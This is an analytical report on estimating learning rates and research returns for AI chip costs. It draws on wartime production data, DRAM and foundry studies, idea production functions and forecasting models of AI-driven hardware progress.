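Anyone who fits a plain experience curve is in effect dividing the first rate by the second, which gives

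estimated b = (m + b·d) / (d + ε·m)

This equals the true b only if m is zero. With any outside progress the estimate is too high. (The model requires b·ε to be below 1, as otherwise falling costs and rising sales would feed each other without limit.)

Suppose, for example, that nobody learns anything from production, so the true b is zero. Outside progress lowers cost at a rate of 0.10 a year, demand grows at 0.10 a year independently of price, and the elasticity is 1. Output then grows at 0.20 a year, because falling prices add another 0.10 to the growth in demand. The estimated b is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, a learning rate of 29%.

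AI chips fit this description fairly well. Some of their improvement comes from chipmaking technology that firms developed for phones and PCs, and AI developers buy more computing power when it gets cheaper. But if outside conditions push cost up, as a memory shortage does, m is negative and the estimated learning rate is too low rather than too high.

The obvious remedy is to include a time trend and estimate m and b together, but steady growth makes them nearly impossible to separate, so the estimates become very unstable. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that adding a time trend to Nordhaus's data often changed the experience coefficient more than tenfold.

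### Evidence from wartime factories

To separate learning from outside progress, researchers need a case where output changed unevenly and for reasons unrelated to cost. US military production in the Second World War is a good example, because orders depended mainly on what the fighting required, and they rose quickly, levelled off and then fell.

Ford's M-20 armoured car is a typical example. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. If economies of scale had caused the fall, the labour per car would have risen when output dropped.

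Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, mostly aircraft. The second has the unit costs of 523 military products at two dates, and the third has contract price indices for branches of the War Department. The table shows the learning rates implied by their estimates, with and without a time trend in the equation.

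| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Time trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Nordhaus was right about the direction of the bias, since the learning rate drops in all three rows when the equation includes a time trend. The drop is about 40% in the last two rows, but a good deal of learning remains in all three. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally, and the published version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) says the same. Current output made almost no difference once the equation included experience and time, so these data give little reason to add a separate term for scale.

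The labour-hours result is the most robust of the three. In the contract-price data, the effect of experience disappears if the model includes a separate time trend for each branch. The researchers also had to guess how much experience producers had before the war, although they say no plausible guess would raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

Detailed studies of individual factories give less support to learning by doing. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer discuss Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber, where productivity stopped improving when production slowed. Thompson's study of Liberty cargo ships found that most of the famous gains in building them came from better equipment. A firm that expects large orders buys better machines, so a real link between orders and cost may not be due to practice.

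A bigger obstacle to applying the wartime results to AI chips is that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas AI chips have become cheaper per operation mainly because buyers switched to new designs. The wartime evidence is therefore more relevant to the cost of making a given chip than to the 49% trend.

Even so, a mixture of the two mechanisms is a better default than either one alone. If outside progress accounts for half of the 49% trend and growth in output slows to 1.5-fold, performance per dollar improves 4.2-fold in five years. With the three shares in the table, the improvement ranges from 3.5-fold to 4.7-fold. Those shares are placeholders until there are better estimates for chips, but they show how much the answer depends on the share due to outside progress, which we can't estimate from the recent trend.

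### What to count as experience

The 26% learning rate is calculated using computing power sold as the measure of experience. This is partly circular, because the curve is supposed to explain performance per dollar, and computing power sold is spending multiplied by performance per dollar.

If buyers spend the same amount every year and performance per dollar rises for reasons unrelated to production, the computing power they buy grows at the same rate as performance per dollar. Dividing one growth rate by the other then gives b = 1, a learning rate of 50%, even though none of the improvement came from experience making chips.

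Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had a milder version of this problem. They calculated unit costs by dividing total costs by output, and output also appeared on the other side of the equation. They checked their results by using earlier values of output and experience to predict the current ones, and their findings still held.

A modeller can also measure experience by counting something other than operations, but this changes b considerably. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total computing power available from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, citing *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), reports that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 1.6-fold a year. The table combines each measure of experience with the same 49% growth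 in performance per dollar.

| Measure of experience | Growth per year | b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power available | 3.3-fold | 0.33 | 21% |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 0.44 | 26% |
| Spending on chips | 1.68-fold | 0.77 | 41% |
| Chips in leading supercomputers | 1.6-fold | 0.85 | 44% |

Leading supercomputers are only a rough guide to the whole market, but chip counts and computing power do grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

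The 26% and 41% learning rates in this table describe the same history and give the same forecast if the modeller combines each with the right kind of growth, so the higher rate doesn't mean a more optimistic forecast. In the slowdown to 1.5-fold growth in computing power, spending grows about 1.26-fold a year, and 1.26^(0.77 × 5) is again about 2.4. Someone who mistakenly combined b = 0.44, from the second row, with spending growth would predict an improvement of less than 1.7-fold.

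For manufacturing, it makes most sense to count the units factory engineers work on, wafers at the foundry and packages at the packaging plant. At the foundry, AI chips share production lines with phone and PC processors. Doubling the largest AI chip designers' orders in 2025 would have raised advanced processor production by only about 12%. Most of the foundry's experience comes from other customers, so a slowdown in AI sales would have little effect on its learning. But in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, where AI chips take nearly all the supply, experience should grow almost in step with AI orders.

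Counting wafers or packages also allows the modeller to separate manufacturing from design:

cost per operation per second = cost per chip / operations per second per chip

An experience curve can describe the cost of making a chip of a given design. The chip's speed needs its own model because a new design can cost more to make and still lower the cost of computing, as Nvidia's B200 did. That model can be either a time trend or one that includes research as a separate input.

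### Adding up the parts of a chip

The cost of making a chip is a sum of parts, and each may follow its own curve. Suppose half of the cost falls 20% a year and the other half stays flat. After five years, the falling half is at 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its starting level. The whole chip costs

0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66

or 66% of what it did at the start. A forecaster who applied the 20% rate to the whole chip would expect 33%.

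Measuring the total instead of one part doesn't solve the problem. The total falls at the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their current shares of the cost. Here that is 10% in the first year. Extrapolating that rate gives 59% of the original cost after five years, which is still too low. The flat part grows from half of the cost to three-quarters over that time, so by the fifth year the total is falling by less than 6%. A sum like this behaves much like a curve with a floor equal to the cost of the flat parts.

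If the cost of the B200's logic fell 20% a year for five years and everything else stayed the same, the chip would cost about $600 (9%) less to make. Memory at the price Bernstein expects for 2027 would add about $7,300, so memory prices matter more than the foundry's learning rate when forecasting this chip's cost.

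## Estimating the learning rate in chip manufacturing

A learning rate from wartime aircraft factories may not apply to chips, so economists have tried to measure one in the chip industry. The two main attempts cover memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and foundry wafers from 2004 to 2019. Both give a rate of roughly 20%, but the foundry estimate ranges from 4.5% to 22.3%, depending on whose output counts as a producer's experience.

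### What engineers learn in a fab

A fab, the factory that makes chips, puts each wafer through hundreds of operations such as coating, patterning, etching and cleaning. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, found that many of these steps depend more on know-how than on science. A stray particle can ruin a chip, and so can a step that drifts outside its physical tolerances. Tolerance errors are the more serious problem in a new process, because engineers don't yet know which settings work or how one step affects the next. New equipment also behaves in unfamiliar ways. To find the cause of a defect, engineers have to change something and run more wafers, which is one reason why learning and output tend to rise together.

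A 20% drop in yield raises the cost of each working chip by 25%. Appleyard and colleagues used yields from eight production processes for 4-megabit memory chips to estimate the cost of starting with low yields. They assumed that each wafer cost $1,000, or about $15 per chip before any losses. On that assumption, one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the producer with the best yields.

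Unless wafers get cheaper, the experience curve for a single process has to flatten as yield approaches 100%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90% of chips can be defective early in a product's life and fewer than 10% later on. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts unit cost by a factor of nine, which takes about ten doublings of output at a 20% learning rate. After that, even a perfect yield would cut the remaining unit cost by only 10%.

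Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to improve yields, not simply from producing more. Appleyard and colleagues, summarising earlier results from the same research, explain that a fab could speed up its learning by assigning more engineers to experiments. If firms assign more engineers to their high-volume products, the effect of volume estimated from a plain experience curve will include the effect of the engineers' work.

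Hatch and Mowery also found that firms lose some of this knowledge when they move a process from the plant that developed it to the factory that will use it. Firms did better if they had a dedicated development plant, put it near the factory and installed the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process also slows learning on existing ones because it takes engineers away from them. Wright's law includes none of these effects, since it treats experience as something that only accumulates and is equally useful everywhere in the firm.

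### Memory chips, 1974–92

Before Irwin and Klenow's study, people in the industry usually quoted a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced one widely cited version of that number to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department report, which had compared average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 without controlling for anything else. More careful studies of particular memory chips had produced rates from 7% to 36%, and one found no significant learning once it controlled for time and current output.

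Irwin and Klenow had quarterly shipments for 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, from chips that stored 4 kilobits to chips that stored 16 megabits. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them. In their model, firms sell identical chips at one market price and each chooses how much to produce. A firm's marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip) is then

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

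where 1.8 is the assumed percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. A firm with 18% of the market, for example, has a cost equal to 90% of the price. (This cost is net of the future savings that the firm expects from the extra experience.)

They then related cost to experience, counting the firm's own cumulative output in full and other firms' output at a discount estimated from the data. The table shows their learning rates with and without a time trend. The 16K chip appears twice because they treated its later 5-volt version separately.

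| Chip | Learning rate | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Average | 20% | 18% |

Adding a time trend to the model hardly changes the average, but it changes the last three rows a great deal. The 1M chip's learning rate falls almost to zero, and the 4M chip's rises by more than half. Steady growth in output is probably the cause, as it was in Nordhaus's data. The 20% average is fairly reliable for the older chips, but a forecaster with data on only the 1M chip could have defended almost any rate below 20%.

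Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by another firm, whether that firm was domestic or foreign. But other firms combined had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a typical firm still learned more from their output than from its own.

Little of this learning carried over from one generation of memory to the next. Experience with the previous chip made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, which fits the way firms entered and left the market. Seven firms with no experience of the 16K chip started making 64K chips, while five firms dropped out.

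### Foundry wafers, 2004–19

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) estimates the learning rate for foundries. Foundries make custom chips, unlike memory manufacturers, whose chips are interchangeable.

Goldberg and colleagues take their prices from a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group. Chip designers report what they paid for each order of wafers, and in return can see how their prices compare with those of other designers. The survey records the wafer's size, its line width (the size of the smallest feature, in nanometres), the number of layers and the country of the foundry, but not the foundry's name. Goldberg and colleagues call each combination of wafer size and line width a technology. They average the orders into 1,847 observations, each covering wafers of one technology made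 in one country in one quarter.

Like Irwin and Klenow, they have to work back from prices to costs. They estimate how readily buyers switch between suppliers, which determines how far each supplier can mark up its price. They also allow for suppliers that hold prices down in order to gain experience. With the markup removed, they explain the remaining cost as follows:

c = S · T · Q · z^β · w^κ · H^γ · error

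S, T and Q are constants for each supplier, technology and quarter. The quality index z reflects the chip's complexity, w is the local manufacturing wage, and H is experience. The exponent γ equals −b in Wright's law, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^γ.

The quarterly constant Q largely serves the same purpose as a time trend. If silicon or equipment gets cheaper for everyone at once, Q captures the change and the model doesn't count it as learning. The estimated learning rate can still include progress that affects only one technology.

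Experience has three parts:

H = 1 + own output of this technology + α · (own output of other technologies) + μ · (others' output of this technology)

All of these are cumulative totals. If α is 0.18, a wafer the foundry made on another technology counts 18% as much as one made on this technology. μ is the equivalent weight for wafers made in other countries. Goldberg and colleagues first estimated the model with both α and μ set to zero, then let α vary, and finally let both vary.

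| What counts as experience | γ | α | μ | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output of this technology | −0.07 | – | – | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Plus own output of other technologies | −0.19 | 0.17 | – | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Plus others' output of this technology | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

All three rows use the same survey, yet the highest learning rate is five times the lowest, and the intervals are far from overlapping. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the modeller has chosen how to define experience.

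The increase comes from how prices move. In Taiwan and Japan, which adopt new technologies early, prices fall quickly in the first few years. China starts later, at a price below those in Taiwan and Japan at the time, and its price then falls slowly. Goldberg and colleagues report similar entry prices for the other late adopters.

Suppose a Chinese foundry raises its cumulative output on a technology from 10,000 wafers to 160,000, and its cost falls by 15%. If only its own output counts as experience, that is four doublings, and the learning rate is about 4%. Now suppose foreign foundries had already made a million wafers, each of which adds as much to the Chinese foundry's experience as 0.14 of its own wafers. Its experience then rises from 150,000 wafers to 300,000, which is one doubling, and the learning rate is 15%. Counting foreign output raises the estimated learning rate because the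 same fall in cost is spread over fewer doublings.

For the same reason, the 22.3% rate applies only to a doubling of H as a whole. Take a foundry that has made 100,000 wafers on one technology and 200,000 on others, while foreign foundries have made 700,000 on the same technology. In thousands of wafers, and ignoring the 1,

H = 100 + 0.18 × 200 + 0.14 × 700 = 234

If the foundry makes another 100,000 wafers on this technology and nothing else changes, H rises to 334 and cost falls by about 12%. A modeller who applied the 22.3% rate to the foundry's own output would predict a fall nearly twice as large.

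With μ at 0.14, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign one, compared with three times for memory chips. This difference may not be meaningful, because the standard error on μ is 0.058, which gives a 95% interval for the foundry ratio of about 4 to 40.

The evidence on learning across technologies is also mixed. Goldberg and colleagues found a clear benefit, whereas Irwin and Klenow mostly found none. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that firms with experience of the previous generation were more likely to adopt a new process, but that experience with older generations made no detectable difference. That seems plausible for foundries, and TSMC told investors that it would apply what it learned from its original 7-nanometre process to an improved version. H gives the same weight to a wafer from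 the previous node as to one from a node several generations old, but a model of the newest nodes should probably give more weight to recent experience.

### How far to trust the 22%

Goldberg and colleagues note that 22% is consistent with what the industry has long believed. This is weak support, given where the industry's 28% came from, and other versions of the same research gave results that did not match it. The table adds the results from an earlier version of the paper and from a set of slides, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025).

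| Version | Own output of one technology | Plus own other technologies | Plus others' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the paper | 3.4% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| Slides, October 2025 | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| Paper, February 2026 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

The preferred rate has been 8%, 44% and 22% in different versions, though all of them use this survey and count the same three kinds of experience. Revisions are normal in unfinished research, and the latest estimate, 22%, is presumably the best. But its interval, 16% to 28%, excludes both earlier figures, so a realistic forecast range should reflect the spread between versions as well as that interval.

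Buyers are much more sensitive to price in the February estimates than in the October ones. In October, a supplier that cut its price by 1% gained about 6.4% more sales at the expense of others on the same technology, compared with 16.5% in February. With buyers this sensitive, even a foundry that had a technology entirely to itself would earn a margin of at most 14% over its current marginal cost. But the earlier version of the paper gives TSMC's average operating margin for the period as 38.9%, and that is after paying fixed costs too. So the inferred costs look too high for TSMC. This matters for the learning rate because the model calculates every cost by subtracting a margin from a price, but it's hard to know whether it pushes the rate up or down.

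#### Low entry prices

A bigger worry is the use of followers' low entry prices as evidence of learning. Learning from others can explain why a follower starts out cheaper than the leader did when the leader was new, but it doesn't easily explain why the follower undercuts the price the leader is charging when the follower enters. Since a foreign wafer adds only 0.14 times as much experience as one of a firm's own, a newcomer should have less experience than the leader unless it has made far more wafers on other technologies. In the example above, a newcomer with no output of its own would have an H of 112 against the established foundry's 234, and its costs would be about 30% higher, so something else must be holding its price down.

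Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, offer an explanation that doesn't require learning. They used the same survey for 2004 to 2010 and found that Chinese foundries charged 17% less than Taiwanese ones for technically identical wafers. Moving a design to another foundry is expensive because a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer, costs more than $1 million and doesn't work at another supplier. A newcomer therefore has to offer a discount to win customers, and it can drop the discount as customers retire old designs and seek bids for new ones.

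In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Board, the same three economists found that the price gap between China and Taiwan narrowed as this account predicts, from 39% in the year China entered a technology to 10% five years later. They attribute the remaining 10% to lasting differences in quality. On that basis, they calculate in an article for VoxEU that the difficulty of switching explained 60% of the gap two and a half years after entry.

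An introductory discount would produce both of the patterns behind the higher learning rate. The follower would enter at a low price, and its price would then fall slowly as it withdrew the discount. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, buyers choose afresh each quarter and face no switching costs, so the model can't account for such a discount. Goldberg and colleagues re-estimated the learning rate under two other forms of competition and got 22.1% and 22.9%, but neither version of the model includes switching costs.

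Early subsidies could also be mistaken for learning from abroad. The supplier constant S captures any cost advantage that a country keeps throughout the period, and Goldberg and colleagues interpret it as an average subsidy. By this measure, foundries in the other countries had costs 4% to 7% below Taiwan's. But an average doesn't capture extra support in a technology's first years, which could lower the entry price. The October slides list this as an unsolved problem.

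The existence of spillovers is much better established than their size. Foundries buy tools from the same few suppliers, so what TSMC and ASML work out together can reach ASML's other customers. Goldberg and colleagues also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Irwin and Klenow found cross-border learning in memory chips, where all producers sold at the same price, so entry discounts could not have misled them. Spillovers also depend on firms being free to trade and work together, and in slides from March 2025 Goldberg and colleagues warn that a more fragmented industry might not produce them.

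#### What the survey leaves out

The survey doesn't name the foundries, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single firm. This is a reasonable approximation for some countries. According to Byrne and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan, SMIC in China and Chartered Semiconductor in Singapore each made most of their country's foundry output, and the three countries had about 80% of the world's foundry capacity. But if two foundries in the same country learn from each other, this method counts it as one firm learning from itself. It can also make the opposite error, because TSMC ran a small plant in China during these years, and any know-how it sent there would count as a spillover to a Chinese competitor.

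The sample also omits much of what matters for AI chips. Foundries make very little memory, so the estimates are of little use for high-bandwidth memory. The closest evidence, from Irwin and Klenow, is more than thirty years old and covers only ordinary, unstacked DRAM. Neither study covers advanced packaging. The survey data end in 2019, before TSMC began volume production on the nodes used for recent AI chips.

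### Why a wafer's learning rate is not one for AI computation

The 22% for wafers and the previous section's 26% for computing power measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second, and their similarity is a coincidence. The 26% includes new chip designs, new nodes and shorter number formats, while the 22% is for wafers on an unchanged technology, after removing all cost changes that all foundries shared.

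An experience curve for wafers misses the fall in cost per transistor that comes from moving to a new node. Byrne and colleagues' estimates imply that a 65-nanometre wafer cost about 22% more than a 90-nanometre wafer of the same size and with the same number of layers. If features shrank in proportion to the line width, about 1.9 times as many transistors fit on the 65-nanometre wafer, so each transistor cost about 36% less. Goldberg and colleagues' equation includes the higher wafer cost in the technology constant T but leaves out the extra transistors.

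Even for a fixed chip design, the learning rate for wafers may be lower than the rate for working chips, because better yield means more working chips from each wafer but the survey records the price of the wafer. The October slides explain that foundries usually bear the cost of defects and make extra wafers to complete an order. In that case, better yield lowers the foundry's cost per order and can show up in the wafer price. Byrne and colleagues instead expect a low-yield foundry to offer a discount, which implies that the buyer bears at least part of the loss. To that extent, better yield could lower the buyer's cost per working chip even if the wafer price stayed the same.

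Higher yields had limited scope to reduce costs in the years that the survey covers. Buyers reported yields above 75% for 89% of their orders from Taiwan between 2005 and 2008, and raising the yield from 75% to 100% would lower the cost of a working chip by a quarter at most. Yields on a new node for large AI processors could start much lower, which would leave more room for improvement.

A cost model for AI chips should therefore apply the wafer learning rate only to the processor silicon, which accounts for about $900 of the B200's manufacturing cost. One doubling of H on the B200's node would save about $200 per chip at a learning rate of 22%, or 3% of the chip's total manufacturing cost, and about $40 at a rate of 4.5%.

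## Adding deliberate research to the model

Most of the fall in the cost of computing comes from new designs and process nodes, which firms have to pay to develop, so a cost model needs research as a separate input. Without that input, the model can't show the effect of subsidising research, or of a shortage that redirects it.

### Why practice runs out

Practice can only bring a process closer to its own best performance. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, model a worker who must choose a setting, such as the speed of a production line, before finding out which setting would have been best. The best setting varies from run to run around an average that the worker doesn't know, and each run gives a little more information about that average. Expected efficiency after n runs is

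efficiency = M × (1 − u − v), where u = u₀·v / (v + n·u₀)

M is the efficiency with perfect settings, v is the variation between runs, and u is the worker's remaining uncertainty, which starts at u₀. With enough runs, u shrinks to almost zero, and efficiency stops improving at M × (1 − v).

Suppose u₀ is 0.4 and v is 0.1. The worker starts at 50% of M, reaches 82% after one run and can never pass 90%. Most real processes combine many tasks, and in the model the tasks' efficiencies multiply. Ten such tasks, if independent, allow a 357-fold improvement instead of a 1.8-fold one, but learning takes longer. After one run, the ten-task process is at only 39% of its ceiling, compared with 91% for the single task. This may partly explain why a fab, with its hundreds of steps, takes so long to reach high yields.

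Only a better process, with a higher M, can raise the ceiling. Jovanovic and Nyarko conclude that long-run productivity growth comes from invention, although learning can have very large effects in the meantime. A worker who switches to a new process also loses some of the know-how built up on the old one. This matches the memory firms that Irwin and Klenow studied, which mostly had to start learning again with each generation of chip.

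### A curve with two inputs

Energy economists have added research to the experience curve by giving it a term of its own:

c = a·X^(−b)·K^(−h)

In this two-factor learning curve, X is cumulative output, as before, and K is a stock of knowledge built up from research spending. Miketa and Schrattenholzer, in *Experiments with a methodology to model the role of R&D expenditures*, call the effects of X and K "learning by doing" and "learning by searching". In Barreto and Kypreos's model, from *Endogenizing R&D and market experience in the "bottom-up" energy-systems ERIS model*, the knowledge stock loses value over time and new spending adds to it only after a lag.

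If output grows at rate g and the knowledge stock at rate k, cost falls at the rate b·g + h·k. We can estimate only this sum from past costs. Suppose g is 0.25, k is 0.10 and cost falls at 0.08 a year. All three rows below fit these data exactly, but they imply different rates of cost decline if one input stops growing.

| b | h | Fall in cost if output stops growing | Fall in cost if knowledge stops growing |
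|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the chip industry, the two inputs tend to grow together because sales pay for research. The blog Conversable Economist, summarising a 2025 paper by Albrecht, Manne and colleagues, reports that TSMC's capital spending is typically 30–50% of revenue and that its total investment, including research, is often more than 40–60%. If research takes a steady share of revenue, a fall in sales cuts both inputs at once, so their separate effects can't be estimated from the data.

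In *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, Jamasb (2007) tried to separate the effects of research and learning by doing for a range of electricity technologies. Lower costs also lead to more installed capacity, which can be mistaken for learning by doing, so he estimated a two-factor curve together with a second equation for the effect of cost on capacity. Research generally had the larger effect, and learning by doing was not stronger at any stage of a technology's development. Curves that left out research overstated learning by doing, especially for newer technologies.

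These results support including research in the model, but the estimates are unsuitable for modelling chips. Jamasb dropped the time trend whenever it had the wrong sign or was not statistically significant, so the estimated effects of research and capacity are more likely to include outside progress. Boucher (2021), in *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms*, also points out that most studies concern public research on renewable energy, and argues for a different equation when private firms do the research, as they mostly do for chips.

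### What steers research

A model with a single knowledge stock doesn't specify what the research is about. John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs, and gains as much from saving a dollar on a cheap input as on an expensive one. Hicks's idea therefore needed to explain why some inventions are more profitable than others.

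Daron Acemoglu gave one in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). In his model, inventors can improve the productivity of either of two inputs. Scarcity of an input has two opposite effects on the profit from improving it. What the input produces becomes more valuable, which raises the profit, but there is less of the input for the invention to work on, which lowers it. With existing technology held fixed, the balance is

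relative profit ∝ (relative supply)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. When σ is below 1, research goes towards getting more out of the scarce input. When σ is above 1, it goes towards the abundant one.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between high-bandwidth memory and processor silicon, is 0.5, halving the supply of memory doubles the relative profit from using each gigabyte more efficiently. If σ is 2, the same shortage cuts that profit by 29%. The lower value seems more realistic within a single chip, since extra circuits can't make up for missing memory when the processor is waiting for data. But for a country that loses access to foreign chips, σ could easily be above 1, because domestic chips can do much of the same work. Research would then shift towards improving domestic chips, because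 their market has grown.

The elasticity determines the direction of research but not the total. A shortage of memory could increase research on saving memory by taking engineers away from other projects. It could also reduce total research, if firms that sell fewer chips have less to spend on it.

### Moore's law took more and more researchers

To work out how much progress a given amount of research buys, economists use an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the standard version, which comes from Charles Jones:

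growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, such as performance per dollar, and I is the research effort each year. The constant θ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles progress, which can happen when teams duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, progress gets harder as technology advances.

When research effort I grows at a constant rate, technology A eventually does too, which requires A^(−β)·I^λ to stay constant. That happens when A grows r = λ/β times as fast as I. So in the long run, technology doubles r times each time research effort doubles.

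Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this framework to Moore's law. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured output as the growth rate of the transistor count, which doubles every two years, or grows 35% a year. They measured input by adding up the research spending of more than thirty chip and equipment firms, including Intel and Samsung, and dividing it by the wage of highly skilled workers. Since effort rose 18-fold while the rate of progress stayed the same, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. In the working paper, they also count research spending in other ways, and with the most conservative they still find that productivity fell eightfold between 1971 and 2014.

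Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5, which is a very good return on research. Each doubling of the transistor count needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. The 18-fold increase in researchers is large because it covers more than twenty doublings.

A measure of research effort leaves out the cost of building chip factories, which has also grown. Under Rock's law, that cost doubles every four years, and an advanced factory now costs over $10 billion.

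Estimates of r also have the problem that Nordhaus found in learning curves, because they are calculated as if research caused all the progress. A forecaster who used both b = 0.44, estimated from chip sales, and r = 5, estimated from research spending, in one model would count the same progress twice.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that, for any measure of research effort, the data should at least rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes this test. Research may still matter, but smooth historical data can't show how much. The right measure is also uncertain. Spending on AI chip design has probably grown faster than spending on semiconductors in general, so using the narrower measure gives a lower r.

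### Hardware research in models of AI progress

Three well-known models of AI progress include chip research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy under AI automation. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether AI that improves AI could make progress accelerate.

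| | Doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of research | Delays | AI's part in chip research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 5.2, falling towards zero near physical limits | One year from design to release | Adds to human research as AI automates tasks |
| *GATE* | 1.8 with the default settings, before a ceiling slows progress | None in research, but only new chips benefit | Not separate from other research spending |
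| Davidson and colleagues | About 5, fewer for cognitive work alone | Months to adapt factories, about a year to double the stock of chips | Does all the cognitive work |

The figures near 5 are not independent, because Davidson took the spending data from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson compared those data with the performance per dollar of graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. The figures for other periods were 7.1 (1970–2008) and 4.3 (2008–2018).

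*GATE* cites Davidson's 5.2, but its default settings imply only about a third of that. Epoch AI chose β to match 5.2 assuming a λ of 0.4, a value from research on a chess program. It then cut λ to 0.14, reasoning that doubling spending yields much less than twice the useful labour. The concern is reasonable, but Davidson had already measured research in dollars, so the adjustment appears to discount for the same effect twice. Keeping r at 5.2 with λ at 0.14 would require a β of about 0.027 instead of 0.077.

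In both models, progress also slows as it approaches physical limits. In GATE, the ceiling is 100,000 times today's performance per dollar, uncertain by a factor of 100 either way. Growth slows in proportion to the progress made toward that ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold improvement is a fifth of the way on that scale, so growth is then 20% slower than it would be without the ceiling. GATE also makes rapid expansion of chip production more expensive.

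Davidson shows that extra research can take effect slowly. He supposes that investors and governments suddenly grasp the value of AI, and that research spending then grows at 17% a year instead of about 5%. With r at 5.2, performance per dollar would eventually double about every nine months. But in his model progress depends on all the research ever done, and one year's spending adds little to that total. Reaching the faster pace therefore takes more than ten years, though a sudden jump in spending would shorten the wait.

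#### Could AI-designed chips speed up their own improvement?

Better chips allow developers to run more AI systems, which could then do more chip research. If research effort grows in proportion to performance per dollar, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ − β)

and growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. All the values in the table pass this test, including GATE's 1.8.

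The estimates of r apply to research as a whole, but AI can multiply only part of it. Chip research also needs trial wafers, test equipment and time in a fab. If cognitive work accounts for a share s of the effect of research and everything else stays fixed, the condition becomes s·r > 1. The share must then exceed about 19% if r is 5.2, or about 55% if r is 1.8.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that chip research alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 65%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They estimate that chips could improve about a millionfold before reaching a basic physical limit on energy efficiency, but that the current type of chip could improve only about a hundredfold. The 65% figure is a judgement rather than a statistical estimate, and it depends heavily on the share of chip research that AI can do without more laboratories and fabs.

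### AI in chip design so far

Chip designers already use AI, but the evidence that it speeds up progress is thin. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI coding agent, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google was including the simplification in an upcoming TPU. Google's engineers confirmed the new circuit was correct. Conventional design software found the same improvement at a later stage, so the chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

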